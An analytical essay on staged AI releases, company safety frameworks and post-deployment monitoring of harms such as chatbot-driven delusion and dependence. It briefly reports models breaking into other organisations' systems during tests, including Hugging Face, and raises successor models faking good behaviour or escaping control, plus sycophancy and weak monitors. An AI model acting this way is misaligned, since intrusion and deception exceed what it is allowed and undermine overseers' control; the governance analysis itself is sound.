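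A company might also fail to notice that the lag is longer than its trial. Suppose the harm takes nine months to surface, and the company releases to everyone after seeing none in a six-month trial. The trial's users will reveal any harm three months later. In those three months, a harmful model would do $15 million more damage than good, while a safe one would bring $5 million. Because the trial was too short to reveal the harm, its chance is still 30%, so the early expansion loses $1 million on average.

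### Delaying only the public release

These models assume that nobody uses a technology until the public has it. But AI companies use their systems internally first, often to build the next ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, 2026) bases an objection on this. Its writer works with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, but the post gives the writer's own views and not the group's. The writer's main concern is that an AI system could seize power, for itself or for a few people. The system that automates a company's research shapes the goals of its successors, so a check before public release may come too late. By then the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape.

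Delaying a release can widen the gap between the AI a company has and the AI everyone else knows about. Outside researchers then have weaker models to study, governments get less warning, and power concentrates in the company. AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it even favors public release before companies use them for that research.

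Several incidents in 2026 support the objection's point about internal use. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Google, Meta and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Delaying public release would not have prevented any of them.

The objection is much weaker for harms that arise from public use. People cannot become dependent on a chatbot that only the developer's staff can use, so a delay protects the public from that harm until release. A delay can also reduce the damage from misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #163* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave cybersecurity companies access so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Delaying public release was useful even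 if nobody learned anything new about the model, because it left attackers fewer flaws to exploit.

AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it considered the risk of catastrophe from Mythos low and would have released the model soon after training. It also concedes that public release helps competitors with their own AI research, which it calls plausibly the biggest drawback of release. A delay can therefore slow the whole industry even if the delaying company keeps working. It can also weaken that company's competitive position. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

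Delaying public release may also lead companies to slow development. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using new models for research on their successors. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls this a step in the right direction but says companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Outsiders will find such internal pauses harder to check than a pause in releases. Tech Trenches points out that anyone can tell whether a model is on sale, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one.

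### Choosing the size and length of a stage

A stage has to last long enough for the harm to surface and include enough people for someone to see it. The rule of three from the previous section gives a minimum size. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a stage needs about this many people:

n = 3 / (p × q × F)

Here p is the lowest rate of harm that would change the decision, q is the share of cases the company hears about, and F is the share that surface before the stage ends. One case may not convince anybody, so for a 95% chance of at least three cases, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3.

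Suppose the company would withdraw a model that seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000, and that it hears of half the cases because it contacts participants regularly. The harm takes at least three months to surface, plus a further delay that is exponentially distributed with a mean of six months.

| Length of stage | Share of harms that surface | People needed to see one case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | No number is enough |
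| 6 months | 39% | 152,000 |
| 9 months | 63% | 95,000 |
| 12 months | 78% | 77,000 |
| 18 months | 92% | 65,000 |

Adding people to a stage can make up for ending it somewhat early, but only if the stage lasts long enough for the harm to begin to surface. In this example, most of the reduction in the number of people needed comes from extending the stage from six months to 12, so there is little reason to wait 18. Better reporting also reduces the number needed. If the company relied on voluntary complaints and heard of one case in ten, a 12-month stage would need 386,000 people.

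The table assumes that everyone joins on the first day and keeps using the same model. People who join later have less time to show a harm, and people who quit may never show it, so the company should recruit extra participants at the start. It should also keep that group on one version of the model, because if it replaced the model often, no version would be in use long enough to show a slow harm.

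Detecting a rise in common problems such as depression also requires a comparison group. If 5% of similar people would become depressed over the period anyway, a study needs about 8,200 users and 8,200 non-users to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the rate among users rises to 6%. If the rate rises only to 5.1%, the study needs about 750,000 people in each group. A staged release can provide the comparison group if the company randomly chooses who gets access first, because the people still waiting then differ from the users only by chance.

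The lag before a harm appears is the hardest number to choose, because nobody has measured it for a new kind of harm. The company can take the longest plausible lag from related harms and weigh the drawbacks of a stage that long. If they are too great, it can expand earlier and keep following the first group. That group will have started months before most users, so a slow harm should appear there first, while the company can still prevent much of the harm to later users.

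## Writing later evidence into the release standard

A company that keeps following its early users may learn, months after a release, that the model harms some of them. Its obligations then depend largely on what it promised beforehand. The main written promises are safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they handle severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI mostly reassesses a released model when it has reason to think something has changed, while Anthropic reassesses all its public models on a schedule.

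### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

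The framework applies when OpenAI plans a new or updated deployment that might cross a threshold and has risks that its existing safeguards report does not address. Examples are a new frontier model, the publication of a model's weights, and a small update that turns out to be much more capable than expected. In each case, an action by OpenAI triggers the assessment. OpenAI addresses evidence from use mainly by promising that if it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI set no deadline for that review and did not specify what would happen to a model already on sale.

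Experience with earlier models can also support the release of a new one. OpenAI's list of evidence that could show a model is safe includes user reports and monitoring of earlier models that reveal no significant unexpected failures. For slow harms, finding no failures is weak evidence unless the earlier models were in use long enough for those harms to appear.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a person they choose decides. Leadership can act without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. The group can also handle a report urgently if OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes.

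In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, largely to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". A serious incident, further training or a riskier use of the model could provide such grounds.

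OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

Evidence of a slow harm could easily fall under one of these exceptions. Discovering that a chatbot makes people dependent doesn't change its capabilities. A company that releases a more capable model every two months is within a month of its next release about half the time. The check also covers only the most capable models, so it could stop covering an older one that millions of people still use. OpenAI would still have to act if the finding undermined its reasons for accepting the risks, but someone would first have to argue that it did.

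A more promising provision requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. A company could use such a record to state in advance the rate of harm at which it would reconsider a release decision.

Updating a report does not restrict a model, however. OpenAI's incident teams can act to contain a problem, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public service already has systems for taking models down. But neither framework has a rule for when OpenAI must use those systems on a model it has already released.

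### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

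In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity and set out the safeguards this required. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. In November, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still sorted models by the High and Critical thresholds.

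OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so anyone judging its decisions on Astra has to read the 2025 framework together with a series of later announcements.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model then available to the public and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. A released model therefore gets a new assessment at least every six months even if its capabilities have not changed, which is an advantage over OpenAI's six-monthly check.

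Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of discovering that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Neither case covers new evidence about a model that is already public.

Such evidence could take about seven months to appear in a report. A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic learned of a problem the day after that date, it could leave it out of that report and cover it in the next one, up to six months later. It could also publish sooner, but the policy does not require it to.

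Anthropic also reviews some of its own past decisions. If it began using a model internally between two reports, the next report discusses whether that decision still seems reasonable given what the company has learned since. The policy has no equivalent for public releases. Anthropic does reassess its public models, but it can do so without asking whether it should have released them when it did, which is the question that exposes faults in a release standard.

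The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide on further deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can demand an outside review. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and has redactions that hide important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

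The table compares what the three documents provide for a model that is already public.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a reassessment | Signs that safeguards are failing, or a significant change in the model or in access to it | Grounds to doubt that the risks are still acceptable | The calendar |
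| Timing | No deadline | No deadline, plus a six-monthly check with exceptions | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | As in the Preparedness Framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Automatic restriction or withdrawal | No | No | No |

Both companies can still restrict or withdraw a model whenever they choose. In April, Anthropic (2026) added wording clarifying that it may pause development whenever it thinks appropriate. But at both companies, the people who approved a release normally also decide whether a finding is serious enough to act on.

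### Harms that the frameworks leave out

All these procedures concern catastrophes. Anthropic defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It deals with other risks through its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's examples of severe harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework* include more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

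The *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit boundary. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition means people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible remedy exists. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

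A slow harm could be large enough to count as severe and still fail that last condition. If 1 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users eventually suffered a grave psychological injury, that would be 8,500 people. But the injuries would build up over months, and OpenAI could prevent many of them by changing the model. A suicide is arguably irremediable, but a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user doesn't naturally fall under any ability in OpenAI's three tracked categories.

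There is a good reason for the boundary. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and a company cannot learn by trial and error from a pandemic. It has time to correct its mistakes when harms are slow. But the frameworks don't require anyone to look for these harms and act on them, and without that requirement a company will not use the time.

Slow harms to ordinary users therefore fall to less formal reviews of how a model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often turns a failure into a fixed test and runs it on later models. Some of these tests check whether a model follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI uses the results to follow progress and notice when a model gets worse, a looser role than a capability threshold has. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*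 describes OpenAI's process for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour, and the company published six reports alongside it in September 2026.

OpenAI can stop a release because of a model's behaviour, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Since its experience with GPT-4o, it has treated sycophancy as a blocking concern, meaning a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their interests. The weakness is that outsiders cannot find out in advance how bad a slow harm would have to be to require a response, or how soon the company would have to respond.

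### Comparing expected harm across access levels

One way to bring both kinds of harm into the same decision is to estimate the total harm a model would cause at each level of access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper from July 2026, compares expected harm across access levels. A simple calculation of this kind is:

expected harm = P × D + N × p × c

P is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe at that level of access, and D is the damage the catastrophe would do. N is the number of users, p is the share of them who eventually suffer a slow harm, and c is the damage per case.

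Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and each slow injury $100,000. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million if only staff use the model, 2 in a million with selected customers, 1 in 10,000 with a public app and 1 in 1,000 with open weights. Before release, the company estimates that the model will eventually injure 1 user in a million. It allows any level of access with expected harm below $50 million.

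Eighteen months after launching the app, the company has 100 million users and knows of 36 injuries, fewer than the 100 its estimate implied. But if the number of users doubles every 8 months and an injury takes 12 months to surface, only about 35% of the eventual injuries have surfaced. If the company also hears of only one in ten of those, the 36 known cases imply about 1,000 injuries, or 1 user in 100,000. The table shows the expected harm before and after this finding, in millions of dollars.

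| Access | Users | From catastrophe | From slow harm, first estimate | Total, first estimate | Total after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Selected customers | 1 million | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Public app | 100 million | 10 | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| Open weights | 100 million | 100 | 10 | 110 | 200 |

At first, the widest access the company allows is the public app. After the finding, the widest access it allows is for selected customers. If the company considered only catastrophes, the finding would not change this limit, because the finding has no bearing on the model's dangerous abilities.

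The company could keep the app available if it changed the model to prevent 60% of the injuries, which would reduce the slow harm from $100 million to $40 million and bring the company back under its limit. If it had published the weights, it could not have reduced access to them in response to later findings.

The result depends heavily on the kind of limit. If each user of the app gains $10, the total benefit is $1 billion, far more than the $110 million of expected harm. A company that only asks whether benefits exceed harms would therefore leave the app unchanged, even though about 1,000 people would be seriously injured and a fix might spare most of them. The company should also compare the current app with a safer version. A fixed limit on total harm can instead be too strict, because a product can exceed it just by becoming popular.

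The catastrophe figures are also much less certain than the injury figures. If the chance of a catastrophe from the public app were 5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the app would have failed the release standard from the start, and there are no past cases to show which number is right. Evidence from use can correct the estimate for slow harms much sooner.

### A model clause

A clause for late evidence needs a trigger, a deadline, a decision-maker and a default action. A company could adopt the following:

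1. A review begins when the estimated rate of a serious harm, corrected for delay and under-reporting, reaches three times the rate assumed at release. It also begins when the company discovers a serious harm for which it had made no estimate.
2. The company decides within 30 days whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the model, and publishes its reasons.
3. An executive who neither approved the release nor answers for the product's revenue makes the decision. The chief executive can overrule it only in writing to the board.
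4. If nobody has decided after 30 days, the company closes the affected product or feature to new users until someone does. The finding also applies to the model's successors until evidence shows that they do not cause the same harm.

In the example, three times the assumed rate is 3 users in a million, or 300 eventual injuries. With the same delay and under-reporting, the company would know of about 11 of them. If its original estimate was right, it should know of three or four, and would have about a 0.1% chance of knowing of 11 or more at any one check. False alarms would therefore be rare, though errors in the corrections could make them more likely.

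The deadline matters because a growing product keeps exposing new people. Anthropic's reporting schedule allows a wait of up to seven months. In that time, a company with 100 million users, whose user base doubles every eight months, would gain about 83 million more. At 1 injury per 100,000 users, about 830 of the new users would eventually be injured. In 30 days, the company would gain about 9 million users, of whom about 90 would be injured.

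The default action, closing the product to new users, is deliberately mild. It stops the exposure from growing without suddenly taking the model away from people who rely on it. The rule on successors prevents a company from ending a review by replacing the model.

### Fixing the clause in advance

The best reason to write such a clause before a release is that the company can decide how much harm is too much before it has customers to lose. Writing it early also makes it harder for the company to keep demanding stronger evidence afterwards. OpenAI never said how much misuse of GPT-2 would have changed its plans, and Merck kept selling Vioxx for years after pooled trials showed the danger. With a fixed trigger, Merck might still have kept selling the drug, but it would have had to make a decision and give its reasons.

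Anthropic's experience provides arguments on the other side. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. It also reported finishing one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A 30-day review of a single finding is less work than testing every model, but a complicated harm could still take longer to understand. The default restriction would then protect new users while the review continued.

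Companies may also abandon a promise once it becomes too burdensome. Anthropic moved away from firm commitments in February 2026, and GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* predicted that some people would be upset that Anthropic no longer seemed to be "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. The policy had five versions between 24 February and 8 July. A company could reduce this problem by specifying that changes to the clause don't apply to reviews already under way.

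A numerical trigger also discourages companies from looking for injuries, because a company that looks hard will reach it sooner than one that does not look. The clause would therefore have to specify how the company searches, for example by requiring it to contact a random sample of users every three months. The deadline, the decision-maker and the default can stay the same for any kind of harm, so there is a strong case for settling them before release. The number in the trigger is more of a guess, and the company should be able to revise it as evidence comes in, as long as it publishes the old number next to the new one.

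## Monitoring a model after release

A numerical trigger for review works only if the company can estimate how often a harm occurs. Companies make that estimate through post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence of how a model behaves after release and the effects of its use. A company can count bad replies in its own records within hours, but it is much harder to find out how those replies affected people.

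### Three kinds of evidence

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) distinguish evidence about how businesses adopt a model, about how people use the resulting applications, and about the effects on people and society.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How soon it arrives | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
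| Integration and use of the model | The company whose servers run the model | Days for that company, months for outsiders who rely on surveys | Heavy reliance on one model in a sector or region |
| Use of applications | The company that runs the application | Minutes to days | Bad replies, misuse, failed safeguards |
| Impacts and incidents | Users, families, doctors, employers, police, journalists | Days for a public failure, years for a slow harm | Injuries, discrimination, lost skills, lost jobs |

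OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, runs them and operates the application, so it holds most of the first two kinds of evidence. With other products, the evidence may be split between companies. When people practise a language with Duolingo Max, which uses GPT-4, Duolingo sees how they use the app. OpenAI's servers process the same data, but Duolingo and its users may expect OpenAI not to look at it.

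The evidence is most useful when combined. Suppose many employers screen job applications with the same model. Each employer's records might show only a few odd rejections, while the model rejects the same people at all of them. To discover this, someone would need to know which employers use the model and what happened to the applicants.

There is little agreement on how to monitor models after release. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. Practitioners repeatedly said that they lacked trusted standards. How people interact with AI systems, an area that includes slow psychological harms, took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so researchers may have neglected it.

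### Measuring a rare behaviour

Pinterest, a site where people share images, measures every day how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which an AI developer could apply to conversations in four steps.

1. **Sample.** The company draws conversations at random. If the behaviour is rare, it can give conversations that look risky a higher chance of selection and then count each of them for less. A conversation with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. Every conversation needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss whatever the risk score overlooks. At Pinterest, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample.
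2. **Classify.** A language model compares each sampled conversation with a written definition of the behaviour and labels it.
3. **Check.** People label a random part of the same sample. Their labels show the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations it flags.
4. **Correct.** The company adjusts the result for both kinds of error:

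true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions in 0.1% of conversations. The classifier catches 90% of these cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Behaviour absent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
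| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

About 92% of the alarms are false, and the flagged rate of 1.089% is almost 11 times the true rate. The formula recovers the true rate: (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%.

But the correction works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.9%, it would estimate that the behaviour occurs in 0.21% of conversations; at 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero. To measure the rate to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 950,000 harmless conversations. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnancies, warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected count becomes meaningless unless the classifier almost never raises a false alarm.

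Having people check only the flagged conversations takes much less work. If they read 1,000 of the 10,890, chosen at random, they should find about 83 real cases. That implies about 900 real cases among all the flagged conversations, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives about 1,000 real cases overall. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.12% of all conversations, if the sensitivity is right.

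The sensitivity is harder to check because the missed cases are scattered among almost a million unflagged conversations. People would need to read about 30,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling risky-looking conversations more often helps here too. The company can also write test conversations that contain the behaviour, though a classifier may detect invented examples more easily than real ones.

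A classifier with low sensitivity can make a product look much safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true failure rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's false-alarm rate. In one set of cases the judge flagged nothing, and the true rate cannot be calculated from that result.

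False alarms also make changes hard to see. If the chatbot began to encourage delusions twice as often, in 0.2% of conversations, the flagged rate would rise only from 1.089% to 1.178%, an 8% increase. A small change in the classifier could produce or conceal an increase of that size. When Pinterest's system shows a sudden rise, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check the ones that affect the estimate most. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the type of content, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%.

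Real harms can be about as rare as the one in this example. Mengesha and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Analysing private conversations

People tell chatbots things that they would not want a company's staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for letting analysts see patterns across millions of conversations without reading the originals. The system groups similar conversations and has Claude describe each group. It can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, whereas a classifier finds only what its definition covers.

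In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for cases in which a user might come away with false beliefs or let Claude make their moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

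Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They did find some users who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it wrote for them. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, partly because the kinds of users who left ratings may have changed over that period.

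To guarantee privacy more strongly, Google's researchers used differential privacy in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). This mathematical technique adds random noise so that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Google later applied it to requests for its image generator, Nano Banana. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), that study would have been impossible if staff had needed to look at users' images.

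Differential privacy makes rare harms harder to find, because a method that hides the influence of any one user also tends to hide a pattern that only a few users share. It therefore suits questions about common uses, such as how many people ask a chatbot for emotional support. To find a severe harm to a handful of people, a company also needs a targeted classifier and a few trained reviewers with permission to read what the classifier flags.

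### User reports

Automated monitoring misses many incidents that people notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Their reports can also reveal failures the company has no classifier for.

User reports and ratings are a poor measure of how common a harm is. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Sharma and colleagues even found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of the harms being studied. Users may be pleased, for example, when a chatbot confirms a false belief.

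People are more likely to complain on social media about faults that make a good post. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, users quickly filled Twitter with examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time in which people described relatives' "spiritual delusions" after weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines but led to no comparable public response. Dai and colleagues suggest that many similar tweets looked like evidence of a fault in the system, while each Reddit story looked like an individual tragedy. The delusions were also harder to fix than the flattery, which OpenAI stopped by rolling back the update.

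### Incident databases

Outsiders depend heavily on journalists for evidence of harm, as Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* points out. Two public databases collect such reports. By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm).

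The totals differ so much partly because the databases collect and count incidents differently. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions, so it reflects what a small group of people read. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories. It groups stories over a four-day window, so it may count an article that appears weeks after an event as a new incident.

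Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases reaching each filter passed it, only 1 in 64 would appear in the database. These filters help explain why the databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. A credit-scoring model that slightly disadvantages residents of certain districts in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

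The researchers searched both databases for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for American incidents in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches. A language model estimated that those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost entirely because two entries summarised many cases. The researchers' estimate from usage data was 4 million conversations. A database count can therefore serve as a minimum, but it is a poor guide to the total.

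The databases also contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public reports usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. Without this material, investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or followed malicious text on a web page. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

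### Treating missing data as missing

Mengesha and colleagues say that one of the main mistakes in monitoring AI incidents is treating missing data as an absence of harm. They propose grading the evidence instead. An analyst looks first for an authoritative count. If there is none, the analyst looks for an estimate from several partial sources, and then for a range from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate and says so.

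The analyst then asks whether use and harm per use are growing. If both are rising, the problem is escalating. If use is rising while harm per use falls, the researchers call the problem "mitigating", even though total harm may still increase. Their self-harm example most likely falls into this category, but after roughly allowing for error they gave that only a 59% probability, with 10% on escalation and 32% on the evidence being too weak to tell. For AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they concluded that public data could not support any classification.

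A developer could use the same rule in its release standard. If it has no way to measure dependence on its chatbot, it should record the rate as unknown. Recording it as zero would let the developer count its lack of monitoring as evidence of safety.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic use of complaints, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator looks for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

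Dai and colleagues' main model is VAERS, the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. A single report proves little because people fall ill for many reasons, so analysts look for problems reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints.

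Comparing groups can reveal a problem even if most people never report it. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million teenage users and 4 million adult users, and the company receives 30 reports of dependence among the teenagers and 40 among the adults. The reported rate is three times as high among teenagers. If teenagers are half as likely as adults to report a problem, the true rate is six times as high. To know which figure is right, the company needs separate evidence on who reports, for example from a survey.

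The reporting system could catch some slow harms that don't show up in logs. A report can describe weeks of conversations, and the administrator can accept reports from friends and relatives, which matters for delusions because the person affected may see no problem. Reporting works less well for a gradual loss of skill that nobody notices.

A great deal depends on who does the monitoring. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix faults, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. A hospital collecting reports on its note-taking software can press the supplier for changes. A government body or charity can use publicity or the courts, but it knows little beyond what people report.

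### What product monitoring misses

A developer's logs stop when the user closes the application. They may record advice to stop taking a medicine, but not whether the user followed it, unless the user later says so in the application. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, and that discovering them depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

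People who stop using a model also disappear from the data. Suppose 100,000 people start using a chatbot and 1% of them develop a serious problem because of it. If 80% of those people quit, compared with 30% of everyone else, only 200 of the remaining 69,500 users have the problem. A survey of current users would give a rate of 0.29%. Such a survey can instead overstate the rate of dependence, because dependent users are less likely to quit.

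When people run a model on their own machines, its developer may get no information about how they use it. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company hosting an open-weight model still receives usage data, but that collecting such data from many small private hosts would be difficult. Employers have a similar problem. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues named staff use of AI through personal accounts as an obstacle to monitoring.

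Effects that build up over many conversations are hard to see even in complete logs. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of conversations and each user has 20 conversations a month, then in a month it could reach 2% of users once each, or 0.1% of users in every conversation they have. The second pattern is probably much more dangerous to the people concerned, but the company cannot distinguish the two by randomly sampling conversations. It has to link each user's conversations over time, which intrudes more on their privacy than checking conversations one by one.

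### Follow-up studies and outside researchers

A follow-up cohort fills most of these gaps. The company invites a random group of new users to take part, asks about their health, work and relationships at the start, and contacts them every few months whether or not they still use the product. With their consent, it also links their conversations over time. The company also needs a comparison group, for the reasons given earlier.

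A large developer can afford such a study. The earlier example of depression required 8,200 users and 8,200 non-users. Paying each participant $20 for each of four surveys would cost $1.3 million. If only 60% of participants stayed to the end, the company would have to recruit about 27,300 people. The more serious problem is that people in distress may be the most likely to stop replying, so the company should make a special effort to reach those who drop out. People may also behave differently when they know that researchers can read their conversations.

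Outside researchers can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, but they need data, and one way to get it is to ask users. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by paid volunteers to study what AI systems can infer about users. The researchers removed identifying details and restricted access to their own team. Sharing such logs more widely is risky because a model can still infer things about people from their conversations after their names are removed. Stein and colleagues add that people who agree to share their logs may not be typical users.

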